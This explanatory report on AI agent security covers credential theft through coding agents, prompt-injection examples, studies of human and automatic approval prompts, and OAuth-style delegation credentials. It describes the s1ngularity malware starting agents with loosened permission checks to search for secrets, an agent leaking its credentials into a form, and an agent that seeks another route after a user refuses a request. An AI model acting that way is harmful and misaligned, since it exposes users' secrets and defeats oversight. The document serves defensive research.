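In the most extreme case, the testers asked an agent to fill in an inquiry form on a mock website for a pie business, and it entered all its stored credentials in the email field. The agent ran on a small model whose developers had removed the usual safeguards. Nobody claimed any authority and the form asked only for routine customer details, so a structured authority signal can't explain the disclosure. Kirk and Daly report individual examples, which can't support a failure rate or a comparison between models.

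In August 2025, attackers used victims' own coding agents to steal secrets by adding malware known as s1ngularity to popular software packages. On each infected machine, the malware looked for agents such as Claude Code, started them with settings that loosened their permission checks, and had them search for secrets. It leaked about 2,000 secrets and 20,000 files from 225 victims, according to Microsoft figures in Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026). Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* compares the method to older attacks that use trusted programs already on a machine.

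The agents' software accepted the looser settings because the malware ran under the user's account, and the user normally chooses these settings. A permission file on the same machine is therefore weak protection against malware. Restricting the agents would have helped only partly, since the malware could probably have read many of the same files itself. Keeping fewer secrets in readable files would have reduced the loss either way.

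### How common these failures are and whether people would notice

Published incidents, like the 17 product advisories described earlier, can't provide a failure rate. Investigators can count the organizations that a known attack reached, but not the thefts that nobody noticed, and companies seldom publish the attempts that their checks stopped. METR did describe one such campaign from May 2026, in which attackers used agents to probe its public systems and tried to obtain OAuth tokens. METR found no sign that they reached non-public data.

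GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol and verified 2,117 of them, about 9%, as valid. Anyone who found a valid secret could have used it, but these counts don't measure how many people did. Huntress's figures for the ConnectWise case come closer to a rate because they include failed sign-ins as well as successful ones. But they cover only one attacker with one set of credentials, and the failures may have had many causes.

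Agents may also be easier to detect than human attackers. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre believes that agentic attack tools "trade stealth for speed", according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). Their rapid retries and bursts of varied requests stand out in a service's logs, while a patient thief with one valid token may never be reported. Attacks by agents may therefore make up a larger share of reported incidents than of all incidents.

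It is equally uncertain whether human oversight would have stopped these attacks. Nobody had to approve the Salesforce exports or the ConnectWise sign-ins, because businesses issue such credentials so that software can work without a user present. A reviewer might have questioned an export of every customer record or approved it as a routine backup. In the Key Vault case, the agent would have had to wait for approval before acting, because five minutes is very little time for someone to read an alert, investigate it and cancel a secret.

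Other victims had plenty of time to react. The Drift tokens worked for at least 12 days after their first known misuse, and METR's key for about three weeks. METR says its staff missed the misuse partly because large evaluations had accustomed them to heavy use and strange error messages. The internal dashboard also did not show everyone the requests that the provider was rejecting for exceeding its limits, and no unusual bill arrived because METR had free credits. METR has since added spending alerts where it can. Nobody at METR saw and approved individual requests, so the case is only evidence about how people monitor a system.

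An approval step can also fail if the request reaches the wrong person. In Okta's Telegram exercise, a message asking the user to confirm the disclosure would have gone to the attacker, who could have approved it. The request would have needed to reach the user through a channel the attacker did not control.

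## Evidence on human approval before an agent acts

Suppose a user asks an agent to email a weekly report to her boss, and the agent adds a blind copy to an outside address. The agent's token allows it to send mail, so the mail service delivers both copies. The token doesn't specify who should receive the report, but the user knows, and she would probably stop the message if she saw all the recipients before it was sent.

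In step-up approval, the software pauses a risky action and asks the user for a new decision, even though the agent already has a valid credential for it. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, compare this with European payment rules, which tie the code a customer enters to the amount and payee she sees. They argue that an approval protects the user only if a compromised agent can't produce it and it covers exactly the action that follows. A button in the agent's own browser fails the first condition, since Hossen's agents pressed it themselves, and an approval that stays valid after the action changes fails the second.

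### Triggers, displays and records

Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway between the agent and the services it uses. The gateway prompts the user for approval when a recipient is new, when a payment exceeds a limit, or when the agent tries to delete something. It also prompts the user after five changes or $200 of spending within ten minutes, so that an agent can't avoid the limit by splitting a payment.

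OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox where it can edit the project's files but not use the network. It needs approval to run a command outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* reports that, in the company's own deployment, Codex also needs approval to reach unfamiliar internet domains.

Many coding agents ask for approval by displaying the command they are about to run, which can be hard to judge. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user's settings approved the action automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some reports involved both.

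*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes software that shows the approver a command's effects instead of the command itself. In one test, the user told the agent to deploy a project by running a certain tool. The command was exactly what she had asked for, but the tool also overwrote a source file. The effects report showed the overwrite, which she could not have seen from the command alone.

Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent frameworks and concluded that none produces an approval record that an outsider could verify. Most store an unsigned "yes" with the state of the run. In the researchers' own gateway, the user's phone signs a hash of the exact request, and the gateway carries out its stored copy of that request. Anyone with the matching public key can later check that the phone signed the request, but the signature doesn't prove that the user read it.

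### The agent's description and the actual request

In October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues tested how much the way a request is displayed affects the approver's decision. The approvers were 15 language models from nine companies, and no people took part. Each model judged 23 harmful and 11 harmless requests, each shown in three forms: the agent's description, a card generated from the request with the agent's description in a box marked untrusted, and the same card without that box. The test produced 6,120 decisions.

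| | Agent's description | Card with the description |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 30% | 98% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0% | 16% |

The email with the blind copy was one of the harmful requests. All 15 models approved it when shown the agent's description, which mentioned the boss and the subject line but left out the extra recipient. When shown the card, which had both addresses in its title, all 15 refused.

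No reviewer could have found the blind copy from a description that omitted it, so the low figure is weak evidence of the models' judgment. The models did much better when the description contained a clue, such as a misspelled web address. The card, which is also a structured item, made them much more likely to question a request. But it contained more information than the description, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of structure.

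Most of the refusals of harmless requests came from a flaw in the test. The researchers had used dummy text in place of real message bodies, and 88 of the 103 refusals cited it. Without those 88, the refusal rate for harmless requests would be about 2%.

Kodathala and colleagues also simulated human approvers with fixed rules. When the agent lied about its action, a simulated approver who compared the display with the task let through 54% of attacks when shown the agent's description and 3% when shown the card. An approver programmed to believe the agent's text let through 54% even with the card, but only 5% after the researchers removed that text. Nobody has yet tested how closely real people read such a card.

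### How people respond to permission prompts

Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, has published figures on how often its users approve permission prompts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an early figure of 93%, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97% by August 2026. Anthropic gave no sample size for either figure.

If 97 of 100 requests are harmless, a careful reviewer will approve 97, so these rates don't prove that people are careless. A better test of carelessness is to show people a request they should refuse.

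Anthropic tested human approval with 1,053 paid testers in an artificial coding environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the idea that repeated prompts wear people down, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because about 83% approved the command even early on. The testers had no real project to lose, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in replacing the prompts.

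In Yan's study, people outside the software industry refused at a much higher rate. The 34 participants who had to approve or refuse every action in a simulated day refused 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the assigned tasks. Several differences could explain this. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount or the recipient. Supervising the agent was the participants' only job, and they should have refused 7 of the 18 actions, so they had frequent reminders to pay attention.

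The same study casts some doubt on the idea that fewer prompts make people more careful. For another 44 participants, a model approved 8 routine actions and left the participants to decide on the other 10, including all 7 that went too far. These participants spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 seconds for those who saw all 18, but they refused slightly fewer of the unwanted actions (53.9%). A session of 18 actions is probably too short to show the fatigue that builds up over a working day.

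Participants did distinguish between actions. Of the 34 who reviewed each action individually, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it post publicly that the user was traveling. Many people might welcome the phone call, and Yan counted it as an error only because the task didn't include it. The participants were supervising an invented person's day, so they didn't know that person's wishes as a real user would know their own.

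Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval and 3% of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic's product data. This suggests that people engage more when they are asked about something they understand. Some of the plan rejections may have concerned quality rather than safety, but they show that users were not approving plans by habit.

Frequent prompts also lead people to turn off the approval step. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts, and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes such choices to sessions with hundreds of prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust.

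Experienced users may be supervising agents by interrupting them instead of approving actions in advance. The Decoder reports that new Claude Code users let about 20% of sessions run with full automatic approval, and that this share rises above 40% as they gain experience. Their interruption rate also rises, from about 5% to 9%. An interruption can correct an agent heading in the wrong direction, but it may come too late to stop a deletion.

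### Automatic review of low-risk actions

Both companies now offer a second model that reviews actions in the user's place. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. Without the reviewer, the other 720 would each have interrupted a person. The reviewer approved 713 of them and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it asked the user.

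An approval rate of 99% is similar to the human rate, so the useful test is again a set of harmful actions. OpenAI's reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went further than its user wanted. Trębacz and colleagues found ways to trick the reviewer into approving commands, and they don't consider it a guarantee of security.

Anthropic's reviewer blocked 937 (89%) of the dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers saw. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands it missed. Having the testers check the commands that the reviewer let through would therefore have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point.

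These commands were obviously dangerous, but the case for human approval is strongest when the danger depends on what the user wants. An earlier Anthropic test used 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, and the reviewer missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated "Clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The reviewer applied a real instruction too broadly, which is the same mistake that agents make with approvals.

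Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested Anthropic's reviewer on deliberately ambiguous requests in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. According to Yan's summary, the reviewer missed some cases in which the agent exceeded its permission. Automatic review is still becoming the norm. New Claude Code sessions now start with automatic review turned on, whatever the user's plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

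### The cost of approving 200 tool calls a day

Yan's participants spent an average of 142.1 seconds on 18 prompts, or 7.9 seconds each. The table applies this rate to an agent that makes 200 tool calls a day, using the proportions in OpenAI's snapshot. The last column assumes that the user also needs one minute to return to her own work after each prompt. The one minute is invented, but some delay is likely.

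| What the user must approve | Prompts | Time spent deciding | Time including a minute to resume work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every tool call | 200 a day | 26 minutes a day | 3 hours 46 minutes a day |
| Calls that leave the sandbox | About 14 a day | 2 minutes a day | 16 minutes a day |
| Calls that the automatic reviewer passes on | About 1 every 17 days | Almost none | Almost none |

The agent also has to wait for approval. If the user is at lunch when a prompt appears, the task stops until she returns. The automatic approver in *Shall We Approve?* took a median of 3.2 seconds per call, so 14 calls a day would add about 45 seconds.

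Whether this time is well spent depends on how many harmful actions it prevents. Suppose the agent attempts one harmful call every 20 working days. A user who reviews every call spends almost nine hours deciding for each harmful call she sees. If she refuses harmful calls as often as Anthropic's testers did, she spends about 65 hours for each one she stops. At the refusal rate of Yan's participants, she spends about 15 hours. If only calls that leave the sandbox need approval, and the harmful call is among them, the 65 hours falls to under five and the 15 hours to about one. That could easily be worthwhile to stop a call that would delete a company's database, but not one that would spoil a draft.

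### Routine approval or rare approval

Supporters of human approval argue that a user knows what she wants and that no token can carry this knowledge. The blind copy supports this view, since only the user's instruction makes the second recipient wrong, and so do the reviewer's misses on vague instructions. But the testers' results show that approval prompts often fail to make use of what the user knows. An automatic reviewer can also read the user's instruction, and the models in Kodathala's study needed nothing more to reject the blind copy. The user's advantage over such a reviewer is what she knows but left out of her instruction.

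The other side argues that frequent prompts train people to click through them, so software should ask rarely and only about effects that nobody can undo. The fall from 17% to 5% supports this, as does the number of users who turn prompts off. The evidence that people will examine a rare prompt carefully is weaker. Many testers approved the dangerous command early on, and Yan's participants did no better with 10 prompts than with 18.

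Asking only before irreversible actions is also an awkward rule. Nobody can unsend an email, so an agent that handles correspondence would still ask before sending each one. Reading private messages changes nothing, but the user can't take back what the agent has seen. In a simulation by Kodathala and colleagues, 35% of attacks succeeded when the agent asked about every action, and 31% succeeded when it asked only about amounts and new payees. Most of the attacks that succeeded under the second policy were actions that no longer triggered a prompt. Which policy did better depended on how quickly the researchers assumed that people tire.

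The data support automatic review for routine commands. Human approval seems most useful for plans, new recipients and ambiguous instructions, provided the approval prompt describes the action's effect in terms the user understands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, and in OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the user still approves which desktop applications Codex may operate.

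Clicking "deny" also doesn't tell an agent why the user refused. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents look for another route after someone denies a request. This helps if the user objected only to the method, but if she didn't want a file shared at all, the agent may try to share it some other way.

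## What agent permissions and credential specifications express

A company might let a purchasing agent spend up to $2,000 an order and $50,000 a week. *Digital Identity for Agentic Systems* (Madhira, 2026) uses these limits as an example of authority that current credentials can't carry between companies in a form that every service would enforce the same way.

In OAuth, the scope for this work might be the string `orders:create`. The supplier's service can check that the agent's token contains this string, but the string doesn't specify the purpose of the orders, the goods, or either spending limit. If the token identifies only the employee who approved it, the supplier also can't tell that an agent is placing the order.

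OAuth scopes work well enough for simple requests, such as reading a user's profile. In *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell consider them insufficient for a request to transfer €45 to a particular merchant. Madhira adds that two services can both follow OAuth correctly but interpret the same permission differently.

Many documents propose remedies, but they differ greatly in official standing. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes OAuth, issues Proposed Standards that have passed public review and represent the agreement of its community. An individual Internet-Draft is only a proposal and expires after six months unless its author renews it. The IETF asks readers to cite such drafts only as work in progress.

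### Tokens that work for one holder

The Proposed Standard *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) describes a token that a thief can't use by itself.

1. The agent's software creates a private key and a matching public key. It signs its request for a token with the private key.
2. The authorization server ties the token to the public key.
3. For each later request, the software signs a new proof. The proof contains the type of request, the web address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The service may also require a fresh random value that it chose itself.
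4. The service checks the signature against the public key and refuses the request if anything doesn't match.

This might have stopped the Drift thefts if the attackers couldn't also use Drift's private key. It doesn't help when an attacker misleads the agent, because the agent's own software then signs the proof. Fett and colleagues exclude attacks in which hostile code runs inside the legitimate program, because that code can use the key without copying it.

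The proof also doesn't cover the contents of an order, so a $200 order and an $80,000 order sent to the same address can both have valid proofs. The standard allows developers to add more of the request to the proof, but each service has to arrange this with the programs that call it.

### Short lifetimes

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), another Proposed Standard, includes an example of a token that lasts one minute. An agent that places a $2,000 order every two seconds would still reach the $50,000 weekly limit before it expires, in 50 seconds.

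Short token lifetimes can weaken other limits. *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (Cruz, 2026), an individual draft that expired in August 2026, proposes hourly and daily request limits. The service counts requests separately for each token and should clear the count when the token expires. An agent that receives a new token every hour could therefore make up to 24 times its daily quota of requests, unless the authorization server also limits how many tokens it issues.

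### Recording who acts for whom

Suppose an employee's assistant agent passes an order to the purchasing agent, which contacts the supplier. Under Jones and colleagues' standard, the purchasing agent's software can exchange the token it received for a new one that works at the supplier. The authorization server can issue the new token in two ways. With impersonation, the token identifies only the employee, and the supplier can't distinguish the agent from her. With delegation, the token also names the agent:

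```json
{
  "sub": "employee",
  "act": {
    "sub": "purchasing-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "assistant-agent" }
  }
}
```

Here `sub` identifies the employee, the outer `act` identifies the agent now acting for her, and the inner `act` identifies the agent that acted before. The employee's original token can also contain a `may_act` entry, which names a party that may act for her. The authorization server can check this entry before exchanging the token.

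The standard treats earlier parties as information only, so the supplier must ignore the assistant agent when deciding whether to accept the order. If an attacker had hijacked the assistant, investigators could later use the assistant's name in the token, but the supplier could not refuse the order because of it.

Revoking a token doesn't automatically revoke the later tokens in the chain either. Jones and colleagues describe the exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. If the employee revokes the assistant's token, the purchasing agent's token may keep working until it expires.

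Two individual drafts from 2026 aim to make these records more reliable. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent an agent that acts for a user across several kinds of token. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for extending and checking the actor chain. Its six variants differ partly in how much of the chain each token discloses.

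### Requests that name an amount and a payee

Lodderstedt and colleagues' standard replaces a short scope string with a structured description of the requested permission. In the main example, a program asks to pay €123.50 to Merchant A and gives the merchant's account number. The authorization server uses this description to ask for the user's consent, and the payment service helps enforce its terms. The authorization server must refuse a description that contains a field it doesn't recognize, so it can't silently ignore an unfamiliar spending limit.

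Like Hossen's envelopes, this suits a payment whose details the user already knows. If the agent still has to choose the supplier, it could do that first and then send the user an exact request.

The descriptions are also easy to misread. An object that lists "read" and "write" together with "contacts" and "photos" requests all four combinations. A program that only needs to read contacts and write photos has to send two objects.

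Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard way to determine whether one description covers more access than another. Write permission may include read permission in one service but not in another. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (2026), an individual draft, would address a related problem by letting servers publish machine-readable definitions of their descriptions and report to a program what was missing from a rejected request.

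### Delegation that can only narrow

When an agent gives work to a sub-agent, it should pass on no more authority than it has. Madhira proposes fixed rules for checking this. A sub-agent's spending limit may not exceed its parent's, its permissions must be valid only within its parent's validity period, and its suppliers must all be on its parent's list. The purchasing agent could therefore let a sub-agent buy toner from one supplier for up to $300 an order until Friday. The supplier could lower these limits but not raise them.

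*Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)* (Kroehl, 2026), an individual draft, has similar rules and requires a service to refuse any delegation it can't compare. For example, a parent agent might be allowed 10 orders an hour and its sub-agent 100 a day. The sub-agent's average is lower, but it could make all 100 orders in one hour. The draft therefore rejects limits over different periods unless the parties have agreed on how to compare them.

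These rules compare each sub-agent with its parent, but that comparison doesn't by itself limit what several sub-agents can do together. If the purchasing agent gives five sub-agents weekly limits of $50,000 each, all five pass. Together they could spend $250,000 a week unless someone counts all their orders against the parent's limit.

### Signed delegation and payment mandates

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a signed credential that identifies an agent, its user and its permissions. This research proposal is not itself a standard, but it builds on OAuth and on OpenID Connect, a related standard for signing in. A service could use the credential to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, and to check whom the agent represents and what it may do.

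South and colleagues give the example of an agent that buys a flight. The user could paste her card number into the model's context and tell it to stay within a budget, but the limit would then depend on the model following the instruction. They propose that a booking service store the card and enforce the limit instead.

The credential can also describe what an agent cannot do. In another example, a physician's agent signs in to a medical portal with ordinary credentials. The agent can read only text, so it bases a diagnosis on the written records and misses a specialist's video. If the credential had listed this limitation, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

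A payment mandate applies the same idea to purchases. The user signs a statement of what the agent may buy, and a seller or payment service checks it before taking payment. Kroehl cites a case study from a Singapore government framework in which a person issues a signed credential before each cycle of an agent's work. The credential lists the records the agent may use and the most it may spend.

Payment protocols for agents differ in maturity. The survey *Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the Agent Payments Protocol, in which agents exchange machine-readable descriptions of a proposed payment before committing to it. As of early 2026, the survey classified this protocol as a research proposal without a widely adopted reference implementation. It described the Machine Payments Protocol, from the payment companies Stripe and Tempo,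 as the most mature of the group, with a live deployment.

In one form of the Machine Payments Protocol, the payer puts money in escrow and the agent spends it through signed vouchers. This is a simple way to limit total spending, but it doesn't stop the agent from buying the wrong goods. If every order draws on one deposit that the company tops up to $50,000 once a week, the agent can't spend more than $50,000 between top-ups.

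### The purchase rule in an Agent Authorization Envelope

Kroehl's draft is an independent submission intended for information, and it expires on March 10, 2027. Kroehl, who works for CryptoKRI, reports that the design comes from a system in production since March 2026. The draft is unrelated to Hossen's authority envelope for browser tasks.

Each envelope is a signed document with three parts. The mandate lists permitted actions, the constraints set limits, and the validity block gives a start and end time. The table shows how the company could write its purchase rule in this format.

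| Part | Entry for the purchasing agent | Would the supplier's service enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | May make payments | Yes |
| Mandate | Purpose: restock office supplies | No, the purpose is a description for audit logs |
| Constraints | At most $2,000 per transaction | Yes |
| Constraints | Only the approved supplier's website | Yes |
| Constraints | At most $50,000 a week | Only if the service supports this added limit |
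| Validity | This week only, with an address for checking revocation | Yes |

The draft has no ready-made constraint for total spending. The company could approximate one by limiting the agent to 25 transactions a week, since 25 × $2,000 = $50,000. This would keep the total within the limit, but it would also block a 26th order even if every order were for $100.

The company could instead define its own weekly limit and mark it as required. A service that didn't recognize the limit would then have to reject the whole envelope. This is safer than ignoring the limit, but the agent could buy only from suppliers whose services support it.

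Someone also has to keep a running total of the agent's spending, because a signed document doesn't change when the agent places an order. If the company approved ten suppliers and each counted only its own orders, the agent could spend $500,000 in a week. A single payment service that handled every order could enforce the limit much more easily.

Kroehl also defines a stricter set of rules, called grants, that deliberately excludes running totals. Any two services that evaluate the same grant and transaction must reach the same result, so the evaluation can't depend on a clock, a counter or a remaining budget. This makes decisions easier to audit, but it means a grant can't enforce the weekly limit. Madhira likewise leaves enforcement that depends on stored totals to optional extensions.

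Grants can also require human approval. The company could allow orders up to $200 automatically and hold orders from $201 to $2,000 for approval, with the service returning "pending" for those. Cruz's draft can list actions that need approval too, but it leaves enforcement to other systems.

### Which failures each version stops

The comparison below assumes that the scope is in a signed bearer token that lasts an hour, and that the supplier checks the token without contacting the issuer. It also assumes that the supplier supports the weekly limit in the envelope and handles all the agent's orders.

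| Failure | Token with the scope `orders:create` | Envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Forged | Stopped by the signature | Stopped by the signature |
| Stolen | Works for the thief until it expires | Stopped, unless the thief can also use the agent's key |
| Stale | Works until it expires, even if the company revokes it | Stopped once the company records the revocation |
| Misapplied | Any order passes | Orders above either limit fail, but the wrong order within the limits passes |

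A thief can't use a stolen envelope without the agent's key, because the service sends a random value that the agent must sign with that key. Each value works only once, for one service and one envelope.

The envelope limits the loss from a prompt injection but does not prevent the attack. Suppose an injection causes the agent to buy $1,900 gift cards from the approved supplier. With the plain scope, the agent can buy as many as it can order within the hour. With the envelope, the supplier would immediately refuse a single $80,000 order, but the agent could still place 26 gift card orders, for a total of $49,400, before the supplier refused the 27th.

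Kroehl acknowledges that start and end times don't show whether the conditions behind an authorization still hold. The envelope therefore doesn't replace a check at the moment of the write, like the one Santos-Grueiro tested.

If the supplier can't reach the company's revocation service, it must normally reject the envelope, though Kroehl allows exceptions for low-risk actions.

### What agent frameworks provide by default

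A detailed credential is useful only if the agent's software can issue and check it. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) assessed three popular agent frameworks and the Model Context Protocol's July 2026 authorization rules against eight requirements. They ran a scripted agent in LangGraph, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the protocol's specification.

| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen | Model Context Protocol |
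|---|---|---|
| Every delegation traces back to a person's grant | No | Partly |
| Delegation can only narrow authority | No | No |
| Credentials work only for their holder | No | Partly |
| Credentials are short-lived | No | Yes |
| Keys and secrets change automatically | No | Partly |
| Revocation promptly reaches the services that check permissions | No | Partly |
| A tamper-evident log covers every privileged action | No | No |
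| Code outside the model makes the decision | No | Partly |

The three frameworks aren't presented as authorization systems. The result covers their default settings, and developers can add these protections, so finished products may have them. The ratings for the protocol are less certain because, in a second comparison in the same paper, Dantuluri and Sundi rate it differently on automatic key changes, revocation and logging.

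They also reviewed nine standards and credential formats, including token exchange and DPoP, and found that none meets all eight requirements alone. To combine these, they built a broker, a small program that sits between agents and tools. For each delegation, the broker issues a short-lived token that works for one sub-agent and covers only its task.

In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent with a broad bearer token could perform all 8,100 available actions. With the broker, it could perform an average of 1.5. The difference is so large because the simulated tasks needed very few actions. The broker also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. As the researchers expected, an attacker who could present the victim's own identity could use a stolen token.

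These tests show that the broker's checks work as designed, but they did not use a live language model. Dantuluri and Sundi also built the unprotected system they compared with the broker, and they work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds, which is negligible next to the time a model needs to respond. The greater burden is running the broker and giving every agent an identity that services can verify.

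### What permission modes allow in practice

Many users set an agent's authority by choosing a mode, such as "Full Access" or "Plan", rather than by issuing a credential. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examined what such modes allow in three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, the open-source OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI. It listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a credentials file. For each of 13 configurations, it worked out which combinations of user, agent and automatic reviewer could bring about each outcome.

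The table covers the nine configurations without Gemini's optional model reviewer. Some figures in the last column were calculated by subtraction from Chen and colleagues' other results.

| Agent and mode | Outcomes possible | Outcomes the agent can bring about alone |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, user approves | 597 | 318 |
| Codex, model approves | 597 | 318 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 599 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 537 |
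| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 537 |
| Gemini, Default | 552 | 79 |
| Gemini, Auto-edit | 552 | 170 |
| Gemini, Yolo | 552 | 545 |
| Gemini, Plan | 76 | 69 |

In Codex, Full Access adds only two outcomes, but it removes the need for a second party in 279 others. OpenCode's Plan mode restricts the agent's file editor without changing which of the 599 outcomes the agent can achieve, while Gemini's Plan mode rules out most of them. A user who knows one product's Plan mode could therefore badly misjudge the other's.

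Chen and colleagues also scored each party. A party receives 1 point for each outcome it can bring about alone, half a point if it needs one other party, and a third of a point if it needs two. Its score is the total divided by 599. When the user approves Codex's actions, the agent scores (318 + 279 ÷ 2) ÷ 599 = 0.764, and the user scores 0.233.

When Codex starts an extra agent for part of the work, that agent also scores 0.764. It has the same authority as the first agent, so the user has two agents to supervise but no additional check on either. Gemini's model reviewer does add a check, and with it on, the agent can bring about only 11 outcomes on its own in the Default, Auto-edit and Yolo modes.

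The scores measure who must take part, but not how carefully they do it. A user who approves every request without reading it counts as much as one who reads them all. Every outcome also has the same weight, so two modes with equal totals may differ greatly in the harm they allow.

### Whether more detailed credentials are worth the complexity

Detailed credentials let a service refuse orders that a plain scope would allow. In the purchase example, the two money limits and the list of suppliers provide most of this protection. Code can check them reliably, and the company knows what they should be before the agent starts.

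The main practical objection is that a long list of new rules could easily add more mistakes, because developers struggle to use even simple credentials correctly. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol. More than 40% exposed tools without authentication, and all 119 servers with OAuth that the researchers tested had at least one flaw in how they authenticated users.

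The drafts reduce this risk by limiting what a credential can contain. Kroehl's grants allow only three types of constraint: an exact value, a list of permitted values, and a range of whole numbers. Madhira's draft allows four core types and excludes regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, partly because different programs interpret them differently. Both drafts require a service to refuse a constraint it doesn't understand, so a service with an incomplete implementation should block legitimate orders more often than it accepts harmful ones.

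Another objection is that even detailed permissions cannot establish whether the user wants a particular action now. Cruz would require services to check that each request fits the declared purpose, but an order for gift cards might well appear to fit "restock office supplies". A service could catch more of these cases if the company also listed the permitted products, but someone would have to keep the list up to date.

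A detailed credential is worth the added complexity for routine purchases if one payment service tracks the weekly total. The company still needs someone to review the goods and the supplier before it pays for an unusual order.
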